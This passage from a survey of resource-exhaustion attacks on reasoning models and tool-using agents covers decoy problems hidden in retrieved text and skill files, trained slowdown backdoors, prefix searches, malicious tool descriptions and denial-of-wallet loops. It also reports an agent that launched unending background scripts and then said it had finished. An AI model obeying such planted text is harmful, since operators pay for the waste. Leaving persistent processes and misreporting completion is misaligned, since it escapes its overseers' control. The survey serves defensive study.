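Here $\Delta_t$ is the amount by which the end-of-sequence token's raw score exceeds the average score of all tokens, weighted by their probabilities. $H_t$ is the entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. An attacker can try to lower the token's score relative to the others, or make the model less certain about what comes next. (The two are not independent, because a change in the scores also changes the entropy.)

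### Overthinking and unbounded drift

Zhang and colleagues sort the resulting long answers into two regimes. In overthinking, the model stays on the task and would stop normally, but it checks, elaborates and repeats its reasoning far more than the task needs. In unbounded drift, the model no longer follows the task or no longer tends to finish, and it typically falls into a loop. Length alone doesn't separate them, since a task may need a 10,000-token proof and a model can already be stuck in a loop after 500 tokens. An answer can also begin as overthinking and turn into drift.

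Researchers understand drift better. A 2022 study by Xu and colleagues, cited by Zhang and colleagues, found that once a model starts to repeat itself, the probability of the same text rises quickly. Each repetition makes the next more likely because the model reads its own output as part of the prompt. Later studies traced part of this to induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and make whatever followed it more likely. This copying helps a model continue a pattern or reuse a name. Models may also fall back on repetition when no plausible continuation stands out.

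The clearest experiment on overthinking is in *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which studied 6,023 answers from a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer, and this one used words such as "wait", "but" and "however" an average of 106 times per answer. Wrong answers contained twice as many of these words as correct ones.

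That could simply mean that hard problems cause both hesitation and mistakes. So Ding and colleagues inserted one "wait" into each of 100 answers that had none. Over the next 20 positions, the probability of another "wait" rose a hundredfold, though it may still have been small, since it was presumably very low before. They also penalised the hesitation words during generation, which shortened answers to a set of mathematics problems by about 1,000 tokens each and barely changed the accuracy. At least in this model, then, much of the hesitation was unnecessary and one hesitation made the next more likely, both of which an attacker could exploit.

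The two regimes overlap in reasoning models. RECUR, an attack that Zhang and colleagues classify as drift, leads a model into repeated cycles of reflection. Each cycle may look like careful work, so the lack of progress is visible only across the whole sequence.

### Aiming at the stop token, or at a loop

An attacker with access to a model's parameters can target the stopping probability directly. Engorgio, an attack by Dong and colleagues, searches for a prompt that lowers the score of the end-of-sequence token at every position of the output. The usual search method computes a gradient for each token of the prompt and uses it to choose replacements that should improve the objective. It then tries a batch of them, keeps the best and repeats the process.

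Geiping and colleagues used the same kind of search in 2024 to induce repetition. They optimised the prompt until the model was likely to write one short greeting 24 times in a row, instead of penalising the end-of-sequence token. The attacker hopes the model's tendency to repeat itself will then keep the loop going. A related attack, LoopLLM, searches for prompts that make the model's next-token probabilities settle into a loop.

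Miao and colleagues explain why such attacks often work less well than expected. The attacker optimises the prompt over a long stretch of output, but the software picks each token partly at random. A single unexpected token can take the answer off the path the attacker optimised for, and the number of possible paths grows exponentially with length.

### Decoy problems in retrieved text

An attacker can keep a model running by giving it a reason to think for a long time. *OVERTHINK* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) hides a decoy problem in a web page, document or code repository that an application will retrieve. When a user asks an ordinary question, the model reads the retrieved text, works through the decoy and then answers correctly. Many providers hide the reasoning from users, who see only a slow answer. If users pay a flat subscription, the application's operator pays for the extra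 tokens.

The attacker chooses the text $z^*$ to maximise the expected number of reasoning tokens while keeping the answer about the same. To find good decoys, Kumar and colleagues first compared types of problem on three reasoning models, o1, o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1. A simple Sudoku took 21,080 reasoning tokens on average. The much harder problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad took 8,923, and a set of questions on quantum physics took 1,464.

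So the difficulty people perceive doesn't predict how many tokens a model will use. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the number of small steps a model can check matters more. In a Sudoku, the model can test each digit, find a contradiction, go back and try another. On a problem whose steps it can't check, it has little to go back to and settles on an answer sooner. They didn't test this explanation separately, and the gap varied a lot between models. On the Sudoku, o1 used more than three times as many tokens as on the Olympiad problems, while DeepSeek-R1 used only about a third more.

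The decoy problems used in the attack were mostly Markov decision processes, small planning problems in which the target model must calculate the value of several states over many rounds. A second language model proposed new variants based on the best so far. The planted text also had to give the target model a plausible reason to solve the decoy without discussing it in the answer. Some versions failed. In one case the target model wrote in its reasoning that the request looked inappropriate and ignored the decoy, and in another it skipped the calculation as too long and assumed a result.

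In the largest test, with nine models and an unoptimised decoy, o1 went from 160 to 7,440 reasoning tokens on short reading questions, which is the paper's headline 46-fold increase. It went from 570 to 7,150 tokens (13-fold) on questions about current facts, and from 1,300 to 7,710 (6-fold) on murder mysteries. The decoy added about 7,000 tokens each time, and the factor varied mainly because the questions took different amounts of reasoning. An operator can therefore estimate the damage better by adding about 7,000 tokens to a normal request than by multiplying its tokens by 46.

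The answers stayed mostly correct. On the factual questions, o1's score rose from 91% to 95% under the attack, and GPT-5's fell from 84% to 80%. But the attack did not work reliably everywhere. DeepSeek-R1 used only 160 to 330 extra tokens on the three kinds of story puzzle, so it seems to have largely skipped the decoy.

Optimised decoys lengthened reasoning more. On 50 factual questions, the best one raised GPT-5's reasoning from about 560 tokens to 15,500. Decoys tuned on one model also worked on others, though unevenly. One tuned on o1 increased DeepSeek-R1's reasoning twelvefold, slightly more than a decoy tuned on DeepSeek-R1 itself. One tuned on o1-mini increased o1's reasoning only 2.9 times.

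### Slowdown triggers

An attacker who can influence a model's training can use a trigger much shorter than a decoy. BadReasoner and BadThink, two attacks that Zhang and colleagues describe, train a backdoor into a reasoning model so that a chosen trigger causes excessive reasoning. They resemble the backdoor that raises an image classifier's energy use only on images containing a trigger. P-DoS, an earlier attack on language models, likewise requires control over the data used for fine-tuning, the additional training that adapts a finished model.

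Some triggers work without any tampering with the model. CatAttack adds an irrelevant remark, for example about the habits of cats, to a mathematics problem. According to Kumar and colleagues, this more than triples the odds of a wrong answer. The effect on length is modest. When Miao and colleagues tried it on school mathematics problems, answers became 1.1 to 1.8 times as long, depending on the model.

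### Searching with nothing but a token count

Customers of a closed service can't see gradients or token scores, but they can count the tokens it returns. *ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses only that count to search for prompts that produce long responses. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called its embedding, often with about 4,000 entries. At that size, a 20-token prompt has about 80,000 numbers to adjust, far too many for trial and error.

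ThinkTrap adjusts only 20 numbers. It collects them in a short vector $z$ and expands them with a fixed random matrix $A$:

$$E = Az$$

The result $E$ is the same size as the embeddings of a whole prompt. The program replaces each token-sized piece of $E$ with the nearest real token in a public model's vocabulary, sends the resulting text to the target and records the length of the answer. It does this for a group of vectors drawn from a normal distribution, then moves the mean towards the vectors that gave the longest answers and stretches the distribution in the directions that lengthened them. After a few rounds, most of the vectors it draws fall in a region likely to give long answers. Twenty dimensions worked best on DeepSeek-R1, because fewer left too little variety and more made the search too slow.

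In June and July 2025, Li and colleagues tested eight models with a cap of 4,096 tokens. On Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral's Magistral and two open models from DeepSeek, the search used only 10,000 tokens in total to find prompts that produced more than 4,000 tokens. The other four, including Lumimaid and an OpenAI model that the paper calls GPT-o4, also passed 4,000 tokens, but the search needed up to 100,000. At the time, a search cost about $0.10 on Gemini and $0.44 on the OpenAI model.

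These results are less impressive than they look. A budget of 10,000 tokens covers only two answers of 4,000 tokens and some short ones, so the search has little to learn from. Meaningless prompts may produce long answers fairly often even without the search. The cap also hides differences between attacks. DeepSeek-R1 used 17,092 reasoning tokens on Kumar and colleagues' Sudokus, so a plain Sudoku would have reached the cap too. Li and colleagues also compared ThinkTrap with decoy problems, but their decoys were open-ended questions about subjects such as physics and philosophy, not puzzles with many checkable steps. Their finding that ThinkTrap beats decoys is therefore weak evidence that it would beat OverThink.

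The prompts didn't transfer well to most other models. Li and colleagues made a set for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained further on the output of DeepSeek-R1. Other Llama models answered them with fewer than 800 tokens, but several Qwen models, which have a different architecture but were trained on the same DeepSeek output, often wrote far more. The weakness apparently came from the training data rather than the architecture. Attackers therefore need a new search for most targets, but the search takes little compute, and even a slow stream of the resulting prompts can overload a small server.

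### A benchmark for over-generation

A benchmark from late 2025 measures how easily short prefixes can delay stopping. Manu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service*, define an over-generation factor

$$\text{OGF} = \frac{L}{C}$$

where $L$ is the number of tokens the model writes and $C$ is its context window, the amount of text it was designed to handle at once. They also report the stall rate, the share of runs that reach the cap without an end-of-sequence token.

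The paper tests two attackers. EOGen evolves prompts of three to seven English words. RL-GOAL trains a small network by trial and error to write prefixes of up to 64 tokens, rewarding it when the target model's answers are long. The table shows RL-GOAL's results over 1,000 runs per model, with a cap of 16,384 tokens. Each cell gives the value without a prefix, then the value with one.

| Model | Average length in tokens | Over-generation factor | Stall rate |
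|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 2,687 → 11,061 | 0.66 → 2.70 | 2.3% → 46.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 1,477 → 8,342 | 0.36 → 2.04 | 0.2% → 28.7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,671 → 3,113 | 0.82 → 1.52 | 1.8% → 0.3% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 369 → 2,055 | 0.09 → 0.50 | 0% → 0% |

Manu and colleagues call Llama-2-13B-chat comparatively robust, and it never stalled. But its answers became 5.6 times as long, the same increase as Llama-2-7B's. It looks robust because its ordinary answers are short and the over-generation factor divides answer length by the context window rather than by the length of an ordinary answer. The measure also doesn't suit current models, because a model with a million-token window would score below 0.02 even if it wrote 16,384 tokens every time.

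EOGen's evolved prompts clearly beat random words only on Phi-3, where their factor was 1.39, against 0.51 for random words. On Llama-2-7B the factors were 0.47 and 0.42, and on a DeepSeek coding model they were 0.49 and 0.50. Similarly, random characters achieved much of the effect of sponge examples on some older language models. EOGen's scores are not directly comparable with RL-GOAL's because the two attackers ran with different prompts and baselines.

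The stall rates in this benchmark are weak evidence about current services, because all the models tested are small and old, and none is a reasoning model. Some are base models, which only continue a text and have not been trained, as chatbots are, to finish a reply.

### Chatter Attack, and a comparison on equal terms

In November 2026, Miao and colleagues published an attack that combines a gradient search with the mechanism of overthinking. They don't try to control a long output. They optimise a 20-token prefix so that the model opens its answer with a short phrase of doubt, and leave the model's own habits to do the rest. The search minimises

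$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{ID}} + 10\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{IA}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{GE}}$$

The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ID}}$ is low when the model is likely to begin with the chosen phrase. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{IA}}$ is low when the model still attends to that phrase thousands of tokens later, at words such as "wait" and "alternatively". Miao and colleagues added this term because that attention had faded in runs where the attack failed. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{GE}}$ is low when the entropy is high, so that the model does not become confident and stop.

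They also derive a lower bound on the length. If the opening phrase has $M$ tokens and the stopping probability afterwards never exceeds $q$, then

$$E[N_B] \ge e^{-\mathcal{L}_{\text{ID}}}\left[M + \frac{1-(1-q)^{B-M}}{q}\right]$$

The factor in front is the probability that the model writes the phrase, and the fraction is again the capped expected length. For example, if the phrase appears half the time and $q$ is 0.0001, a cap of 16,384 guarantees an average of at least about 4,000 tokens. The bound holds, but the link between $q$ and the other two terms assumes that more attention to the phrase makes stopping less likely. The evidence for that assumption is experimental. The attack produced 8,088 tokens on average with $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ID}}$ alone and 13,346 with all three terms, so most of the attack's effect came from the opening phrase.

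The paper's comparison is valuable because it tests every method on the same questions and models, with the same cap. Besides the attacks already described, it includes the Excessive Reasoning Attack, which is also a gradient search, and two simpler methods. In one, GPT-5-mini repeatedly rewrites the prefix to get longer answers. The other is a hand-written request for an exhaustive answer. The table gives the average number of output tokens on 100 school mathematics problems, with a cap of 16,384 tokens.

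| Method | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | QwQ-32B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 424 | 991 | 253 |
| Repeated greeting | 1,159 | 829 | 364 |
| Engorgio | 569 | 1,450 | 850 |
| Excessive Reasoning Attack | 546 | 2,748 | 420 |
| CatAttack | 482 | 1,756 | 464 |
| OverThink, best of four versions | 851 | 2,314 | 859 |
| Prefix rewritten by GPT-5-mini | 1,457 | 2,574 | 504 |
| Hand-written request | 884 | 2,634 | 1,055 |
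| Chatter Attack, black-box | 7,847 | 3,150 | 1,183 |
| Chatter Attack, white-box | 13,346 | 3,298 | 1,980 |

The headline figure of 31.5 times comes from the smallest model. On QwQ-32B, the white-box attack made answers 3.3 times as long, and its lead over the Excessive Reasoning Attack is within the margin of error. On the same model, politely asking for thoroughness worked better than most of the published attacks, and on gpt-oss-20b it worked better than all of them except Chatter Attack. Any new method should have to beat this baseline, which is free and needs no access to the model.

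OverThink looks much weaker here than in Kumar and colleagues' tests. They found that their own decoys increased o1's reasoning almost fifteenfold, while CatAttack and a newer rival, ReasoningBomb, barely lengthened it. Researchers tune their own method more carefully than a rival's, and the two papers also use different models and tasks. OverThink was designed for applications that retrieve text, and a school mathematics problem has no document to hide a decoy in.

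Chatter Attack is also easier to notice. The prefix is gibberish, and the 7B model's accuracy fell from 99% to 70% on the school problems and from 93% to 16% on harder ones, mainly because many answers hit the cap before they reached a result. In one of the paper's examples, the model mistook the prefix for an encryption puzzle and used all 16,384 tokens on it instead of doing a simple sum about wages. This counts as drift by Zhang and colleagues' criteria, but it is harder to spot because every paragraph looked like reasoning and none of the text repeated word for word.

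The black-box version replaces the gradients with a statistical model that uses earlier attempts to predict which prefixes are worth trying. Its objective still uses the probabilities of output tokens, and it needs more information than ThinkTrap. Li and colleagues point out that popular services typically do not reveal these probabilities.

Temperature, the setting for how randomly the software picks each token, also has opposite effects on the two attacks, so an operator can't defend against both by adjusting it. A higher temperature lengthened the answers to ThinkTrap's prompts, probably because it makes the end-of-sequence token less likely at the points where that token would normally be picked. It shortened the answers to Chatter Attack, from 14,984 tokens at a temperature of 0.2 to 8,356 at 1.0, because random choices sometimes stopped the model from expressing doubts.

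### How newer reasoning models respond

Most of these results concern models that providers have since replaced, but a few tests from 2026 include newer ones. Miao and colleagues ran their black-box attack on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion parameters. Its output on school mathematics problems grew about 12-fold, from 240 to 2,860 tokens. On harder work it grew about threefold, from 3,267 to 10,577 tokens on expert-level exam questions and from 5,980 to 15,316 on tasks in a computer terminal. They also sent prefixes made for small open models, unchanged, to OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, and its output roughly doubled.

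Kumar and colleagues compared successive models from the same companies on factual questions with the same type of decoy. Under attack, OpenAI's o3-mini used 2,180 reasoning tokens and the later GPT-5 used 3,610. Both used about 560 without the attack, so the decoy added more tokens for GPT-5. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet used 1,710 under attack, and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, used 3,900. Kumar and colleagues conclude that models are becoming more vulnerable. For the Claude models, this holds only if the newer model doesn't also reason longer about ordinary questions. Either way, better reasoning has not led these models to ignore an irrelevant problem. Neither paper tests GPT-6 or Gemini 4.

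Decoys can also be visual. Kumar and colleagues added distracting details, such as an unusual art style or text in another language, to photographs of everyday objects. Claude Sonnet 5's reasoning became 1.5 times as long, and that of Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model, became 2.7 times as long, but the test used only 15 altered images.

The effect on coding agents varied more. Kumar and colleagues hid decoys in files that the agents read before starting work. The most effective place was a skill file, which contains instructions for a particular kind of task. Reasoning rose from 722 to 9,175 tokens in OpenCode with Kimi K2.6, from 186 to 795 in OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4, and from 225 to 622 in Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5. All the finished programs passed their tests. Most of Codex's extra tokens were in its other output, which rose from about 2,700 to 9,900 tokens. Because Codex can run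 code, it wrote extra programs to solve the decoy rather than relying on reasoning alone.

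## Agents that loop, and histories billed again at every step

A limit on the length of each reply caps what an attacker can gain from one overlong answer, but it doesn't cap an agent's total consumption, because the host calls the model again after every tool result. If each reply can have up to $M$ tokens and the host makes $n$ calls, the agent can write up to $nM$ tokens for a single request. Input can add even more, because each call normally includes the whole history (the instructions, the tool descriptions, the user's request and everything the tools have returned so far), and the provider charges for all of it again.

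The loop usually ends when the model writes a message that doesn't request a tool. Hosts also limit the number of rounds in case that never happens. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) lists limits of 40 rounds, 40 turns and 25 steps for three agent set-ups. An attacker who can keep the model requesting tools can still prolong the loop considerably within those limits.

### Why the total grows so fast

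Suppose the first prompt has $P$ tokens, each tool call returns $T$ tokens, and the host keeps everything. The first call reads $P$ tokens, the second $P+T$, the third $P+2T$, and so on. Over $N$ calls, the model reads

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(P+(i-1)T\bigr) = NP + \frac{N(N-1)}{2}\,T$$

(This leaves out the model's own messages, which the host also sends back.)

If the first prompt is 2,000 tokens, each tool result is 5,000 tokens and the agent calls the model 20 times, the first term is 40,000 and the second is 190 × 5,000 = 950,000. The total is 990,000 input tokens, or 495 times the input of the first call. The tools returned only 95,000 tokens before the last call, so the provider charged for each of them ten times on average.

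If the agent stops after 10 calls, the total is 245,000. Doubling the number of calls therefore quadruples the input, while doubling the size of the results only about doubles it, so an attacker gains more by keeping the agent going than by sending it longer texts.

Even without an attacker, an agent that reads 19 long documents one after another uses as many tokens as the one in this example. *Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents* (2025) found that most of the extra input in ordinary agent runs, compared with plain chat, came from resending instructions, tool descriptions, history and recent results. Prompts also grew roughly in line with the number of tools switched on, whether or not the agent used them.

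The growth slows once the history fills the model's context window, because the host then has to cut or summarise it. Many providers also store the processed form of a prompt's opening and charge less when a later prompt begins with the same text, so the bill rises more slowly than the token count.

### Denial of wallet

Attacks that run up the victim's bill are called denial of wallet, a term that comes from serverless computing. In this kind of cloud service, a customer uploads a function, and the provider runs as many copies as the incoming requests need and charges for each run. A flood of requests that would have knocked out a single server may not interrupt such a service, but the customer has to pay for the extra runs. Kelly, Glavin and Barrett defined denial of wallet in this setting in 2021 as forced financial exhaustion in pay-as-you-go services.

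*Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who controls only the content returned by one remote service that the agent already uses. The attacker can't change the user's request, the tool's description or the host's settings. In the paper's example, a user asks for a report and the agent searches a document service. The service returns a plausible page with extra text in it and an invitation to fetch the next page. Anyone running the agent on a model billed by the token then pays for that extra text again on every later call, though the attacker sent it only once.

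They first checked the mechanism in eight short sessions with a model identified as gpt-5.5. The agent had to retrieve three pages, and in some sessions the tool added 400 useless tokens to its results. When it did so only on the first page, each of the three later calls was larger by 404 to 407 tokens, although the later pages were clean. When it did so on every page, the excess grew from 404 to 812 and then 1,214 tokens. That adds up to 2,430, and the formula's second term predicts 2,400 for four calls. The agent found the right document and summarised the event correctly in all eight sessions, so a user who looked only at the answer would have noticed nothing. (The token counts come from six sessions, because the other two had unexplained jumps.)

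### 14,293 times the first call

The main experiment had 243 runs, some under attack and some with harmless tools, across six model families. Zhang, Xia and colleagues tried several forms of the attack. The simplest returned about the same amount of padding each time and requested another call. Others changed the format between calls, spread the loop over several tools, started small and grew later, or requested long written analyses from the model.

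For each run, they divided the session's total input tokens by the input tokens of the first call. This ratio was 495 in the example above. The table gives the ratio for harmless runs and for the simplest attack.

| Model | Harmless runs, median | Attack, median | Attack, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.6 | 5,778 | 11,116 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 35.2 | 107 | 193 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 42.3 | 40 | 40 |
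| Mistral-Large | 23.7 | 4,337 | 14,293 |
| Nemotron-120B | 55.1 | 3,600 | 3,602 |
| Qwen-3-235B | 1.0 | 834 | 1,461 |

The maximum factor of 14,293 is relative to the first call of the same session, not to an ordinary session. Harmless runs on Mistral-Large already reached a median factor of 24, and a typical attack raised that about 180-fold. This comparison is rough because the harmless runs had a different task and so a different first prompt.

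A short first prompt also inflates the factor. If the first prompt in the earlier example had 200 tokens instead of 2,000, the total would fall from 990,000 to 954,000 tokens, but the factor would rise from 495 to 4,770.

The simplest attack achieved nothing on Llama-3.3-70B because the model always stopped within two turns. The version that started small and grew later reached a median of 113 on the same model. Across all the models and attacks, the factor tended to rise with the number of turns (a correlation of 0.79), as expected from the formula.

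Zhang, Xia and colleagues also compared harmless and attacked sessions that had the same four turns. The attacks raised the cost to at most 1.31 times that of the harmless session, and one didn't raise it noticeably. Padding alone is a weak attack, at least in short sessions, and the large increases come from getting the agent to continue.

A host could avoid paying for old results by deleting them, but the agent often needs them. On tasks that depended on earlier results, agents whose host deleted them solved 2 of 12, while those that kept everything solved at least 10. Keeping the raw history raised the average cost by 21 to 36% on tasks that didn't need it. (The same researchers tested safeguards in the host that keep the useful part of the history and stop sessions that grow suspiciously fast.)

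### A large factor and a small bill

Across 78 sessions on models with a published price, 69 of them under attack, the attacked sessions cost an average of $0.82 at list prices and the harmless ones $0.014. The most expensive attacked session cost $3.40, and the most expensive harmless one cost $0.025.

Token use can grow by a factor of thousands and still cost only a few dollars, because input tokens are cheap and the first calls were small. For example, if a first call has 100 tokens, 14,293 times as many is about 1.4 million tokens, which cost less than $3 at $2 per million.

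An operator needs the dollar figure to know what the attack costs. A person running one agent a few times a day would find $3.40 an annoyance, but if a company's agents call a compromised tool 10,000 times a day, the daily bill would be about $8,200 at the average cost of an attacked session, compared with $140 for harmless sessions. The factor, unlike the dollar figure, shows how poorly the size of the original request predicts the eventual cost. A host that checks only the first prompt would let all these sessions through. The dollar amounts will also go out of date faster than the token counts, because prices differ between models and change over time.

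Such an attack could cost more than $3.40. Zhang, Xia and colleagues ran their live experiments under limits on turns and spending, and a host without such limits might let a session run for much longer. But their list-price figures don't include discounts for repeated prompts, and most of the models they tested have newer successors, which may be better at recognising a pointless chain of pages.

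### Tools that withhold the result

The attack in *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) increases what the model writes, whereas most of the attacks so far increase what it reads. The researchers turned benign tools into malicious ones by editing only the text that the model sees. An altered tool takes the agent through several stages of an invented procedure, each requiring a long piece of meaningless text, before it returns the correct result. The model writes that text in its tool calls, where users rarely look.

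They tested six open models in a simulated agent, on two collections of tasks that needed only one tool. Each reply was limited to 16,384 tokens, but over several calls the agents wrote an average of between 57,000 and 90,000 tokens per task. The largest increase was 658-fold, for Mistral Large on one of the collections, where it wrote 57,255 tokens per task with the malicious tools and 87 with the honest versions.

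Seed-32B wrote 85,037 tokens per task on the other collection, about 50% more than Mistral Large did in the record case. Its output rose by a factor of only 66, because it already wrote 1,298 tokens per task with benign tools. The paper describes the factor of 658 as an increase in cost per query, but it is a ratio of output tokens, and the bill would also include the input. Energy use rose about as steeply as output, by factors of 100 to 561, and other requests on the same server slowed down.

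Most of the final answers were still correct. Llama-3.3-70B completed 98.1% of one set of tasks with benign tools. With the malicious ones, it went through the whole procedure and still got the right answer in 96.2% of cases. Other models had larger drops, such as Qwen-3-32B, which fell from 94.6% to 80.5%.

As with the long answers in the previous section, a simple attack can achieve much of the effect. A handwritten version of the malicious tools got most models to write 33,000 to 71,000 tokens. Zhou and colleagues then used an automatic search to improve the wording, which mainly made the attack more reliable. On Qwen, the share of tasks on which it worked without spoiling the answer rose from 51% to 81%.

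### The same idea in a working agent

The simulated agents had to write out the text themselves. Many real agents can run code, and a short program can produce thousands of tokens of filler. In *Clawdrain*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried a similar procedure on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a model to a person's files, messages and command line. They hid the procedure in a skill, which anyone can publish for others to install. The skill presented the procedure as a check required by the data provider.

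The first version of the paper, from March 2026, reported a 6- to 7-fold increase in tokens. The revised version, which covers three commercial models, reports 2.7 to 16.4 times as many input tokens as a normal request on the same model without the malicious skill. The table shows the most demanding setting.

| Model | Input tokens, normal request | Input tokens, malicious skill | Factor | Cost per request |
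|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13,337 | 218,697 | 16.4 | $0.02 → $0.29 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 54,011 | 154,844 | 2.9 | $0.008 → $0.023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60,593 | 310,394 | 5.1 | $0.19 → $1.01 |

Claude read the most tokens and cost the most, but Gemini had the largest factor because its normal request was so small. When Dong, Lu and colleagues compared one Gemini run with a matching run of the same task, the factor was 8.9.

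The three models wrote only about 570 to 5,300 tokens, far fewer than 60,000, because they soon wrote scripts to produce the filler. DeepSeek did so almost immediately, and making the filler forty times longer hardly changed its consumption. The attack still cost something because the host resent the instructions, skills and history at every extra step. In the demanding setting, the provider had already processed and stored about 90 to 95% of the input, so the true bills would be lower than the table suggests.

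This considerably corrects *Beyond Max Tokens*. An agent that can run code avoids most of the writing and is left mainly with repeated reading, which is cheaper. But a more capable agent doesn't always cost less. In the demanding setting, Claude used up its context window, had to summarise its history and failed to return the result, though the user would still have paid a dollar.

Dong, Lu and colleagues also point out that an attack can succeed without being stealthy. A user can see the agent following a strange procedure in a chat window that displays tool calls. A terminal that shows only progress messages may hide it, and nobody may be watching a scheduled task.

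### Work that never counts as finished

An attacker can also use tools that report accurately and interfere with the agent's condition for stopping. *OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026) considers a business service that sells agents by subscription, so the provider pays for the tokens. The attacker is a customer who adds a tool that reports the status of a background process, and who asks the agent to confirm that the process has finished before stopping. If the service keeps receiving updates, the process never finishes, and the agent keeps checking.

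Neither the tool nor the request has to contain anything false. Each call to the tool ends normally with an accurate report. Without ongoing updates, the agent stops after a check or two. In one example, the agent had to create a channel for a team and post a message. It normally made 5 tool calls, but with the added tool and request it made 200, the limit, in all three attempts. It still created the channel correctly.

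The largest increase was 93.88 times as many requests to the service as in a baseline run, which was either the original task alone or the same tool and request with nothing pending. Yu and colleagues used recent models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the problem still affects newer models. However, the result comes from selected tasks, and the researchers arranged for the status to stay pending. In a real service, the attacker would need a process that actually stays busy, or would have to wait for one.

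Tools can also make an agent loop by referring it from one to another. Zhang, Xia and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Lee and colleagues that reports up to 142 times as many tokens from such loops, but they don't give its baseline, so we can't tell how these loops compare with the other attacks.

Some weaknesses are in the agent's software rather than in the model's tendency to keep going. In AgentDoS, presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026, Luo and colleagues searched for them with fuzzing, which means running a program on many generated inputs to find failures. They directed the search towards particular parts of the code and found 36 vulnerabilities that let someone exhaust an agent's resources, spread over 16 of the 20 open-source agents they tested. This suggests that developers rarely treat resource consumption as a security matter, although the count doesn't show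 how much damage each flaw could do.

### Agents that keep each other busy

When agents can message one another, one agent's output becomes another's input, and neither may have a reason to stop. The survey of resource threats by Zhang and colleagues describes CORBA, an attack that uses a prompt to make an agent send the same prompt to others. Each agent that receives it joins the loop and passes it on, so the attacker needs to reach only one agent.

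In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks testing OpenClaw agents that had email, a shared chat server and a command line. One researcher, who was not the agents' owner, tried four times to create a loop between two of the agents without using a self-copying prompt.

The first attempt failed because an agent called Ash, asked to watch its files until nothing changed, found after about three minutes that they were stable and stopped. In the second, each check would change the file that Ash was watching. Ash didn't loop this time either, but it started two background scripts with no end condition and reported that it had finished. In the third, Ash contacted a second agent, Flux, which mistook its own messages for those of a twin. The confusion lasted about six minutes.

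The fourth attempt worked. The researcher told each agent to answer whatever the other posted and add a question. Nine days later they were still talking and had designed a protocol for working together. Flux had also set up a scheduled job to check for new messages indefinitely.

The exchange had used about 60,000 tokens, roughly as many as a single task in *Beyond Max Tokens*. A loop can evidently last for days without using many tokens if the agents write little and slowly. The background scripts may be more troublesome, because they keep running after the conversation that started them has ended, and stopping the model won't necessarily stop them.

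The idea for the experiment came from a false alarm. The owner had seen two agents in a long conversation, mistaken it for a loop, panicked and taken one of them down. It turned out that a person had been prompting them every few messages.

### Runaway loops without an attacker

Agents also get into expensive loops by accident. A tool fails, the model tries again with a small change, the error message is added to the history, and the next attempt costs more. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) collected reports of unexpected spending from the public issue trackers of 21 agent projects and confirmed 63 incidents between 2023 and 2026. In the worst incident, a user reported about $2,150 in unintended charges.

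Another involved Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. When a conversation grows too long, the host compacts it, replacing the history with a summary. Here the compaction went into a loop, and one user spent $235 in four days. Khan found at least ten similar reports about the same program between August and December 2025. In another incident, a framework wasted tokens on a second model that observed the agent's work. A single call to this observer could take in up to 2 million tokens.

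Retry loops were the largest group, with 27 of the 110 entries in the full catalogue, which also includes missing features and requests for spending limits. The grouping is uncertain, because two people who sorted the entries independently agreed only moderately. Khan looked for projects and reports that mentioned these accidents, so the catalogue can't show how common they are, only that they have happened repeatedly in software by different developers.

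The worst accident cost about 630 times as much as the most expensive session in the attack experiments. This doesn't mean that accidents are more dangerous than attacks, because the researchers watched their experiments and limited the spending, while some of the users learned of the accidents from their bills.

*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) includes false errors and timeouts among the ways an attacker can make an agent retry. A broken tool can send the same messages. To tell whether a failure was accidental or arranged, an operator has to look at who controls the tool and whether its replies make sense, not at how many tokens the agent used. The token count is enough to decide when to stop paying, though, and a spending limit that works against one kind of failure also works against the other (and perhaps against an agent that misbehaves in other ways).

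Developers often fixed these bugs quickly, some within a day of the first report. But Khan found no case in which they had stopped an overrun before any user paid for it, which is partly to be expected in a catalogue of overruns.

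## How costly requests turn into outages and bills

An agent stuck in a loop can cost its owner $2,000 without other users noticing. They notice only when the extra work competes with theirs for the same accelerators, and how badly it affects them depends on how the server shares the accelerators among requests.

### How requests share a server

Servers process requests in batches, so that they fetch the model's parameters only once per step for all of them. When an answer ends, the software gives its place in the batch to the next request in the queue. (Older software kept a batch together until its longest answer had finished, so one very long answer could hold up all the others.)

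Users experience this as a wait for the first token and then a certain number of tokens per second. Crowding makes both worse, because new requests wait longer for a place and each step takes longer when the batch is larger.

The number of places depends mainly on the size of the requests' KV caches. For each token, a cache takes up

$$2 \times \text{layers} \times \text{key-value heads} \times \text{width} \times \text{bytes per value}$$

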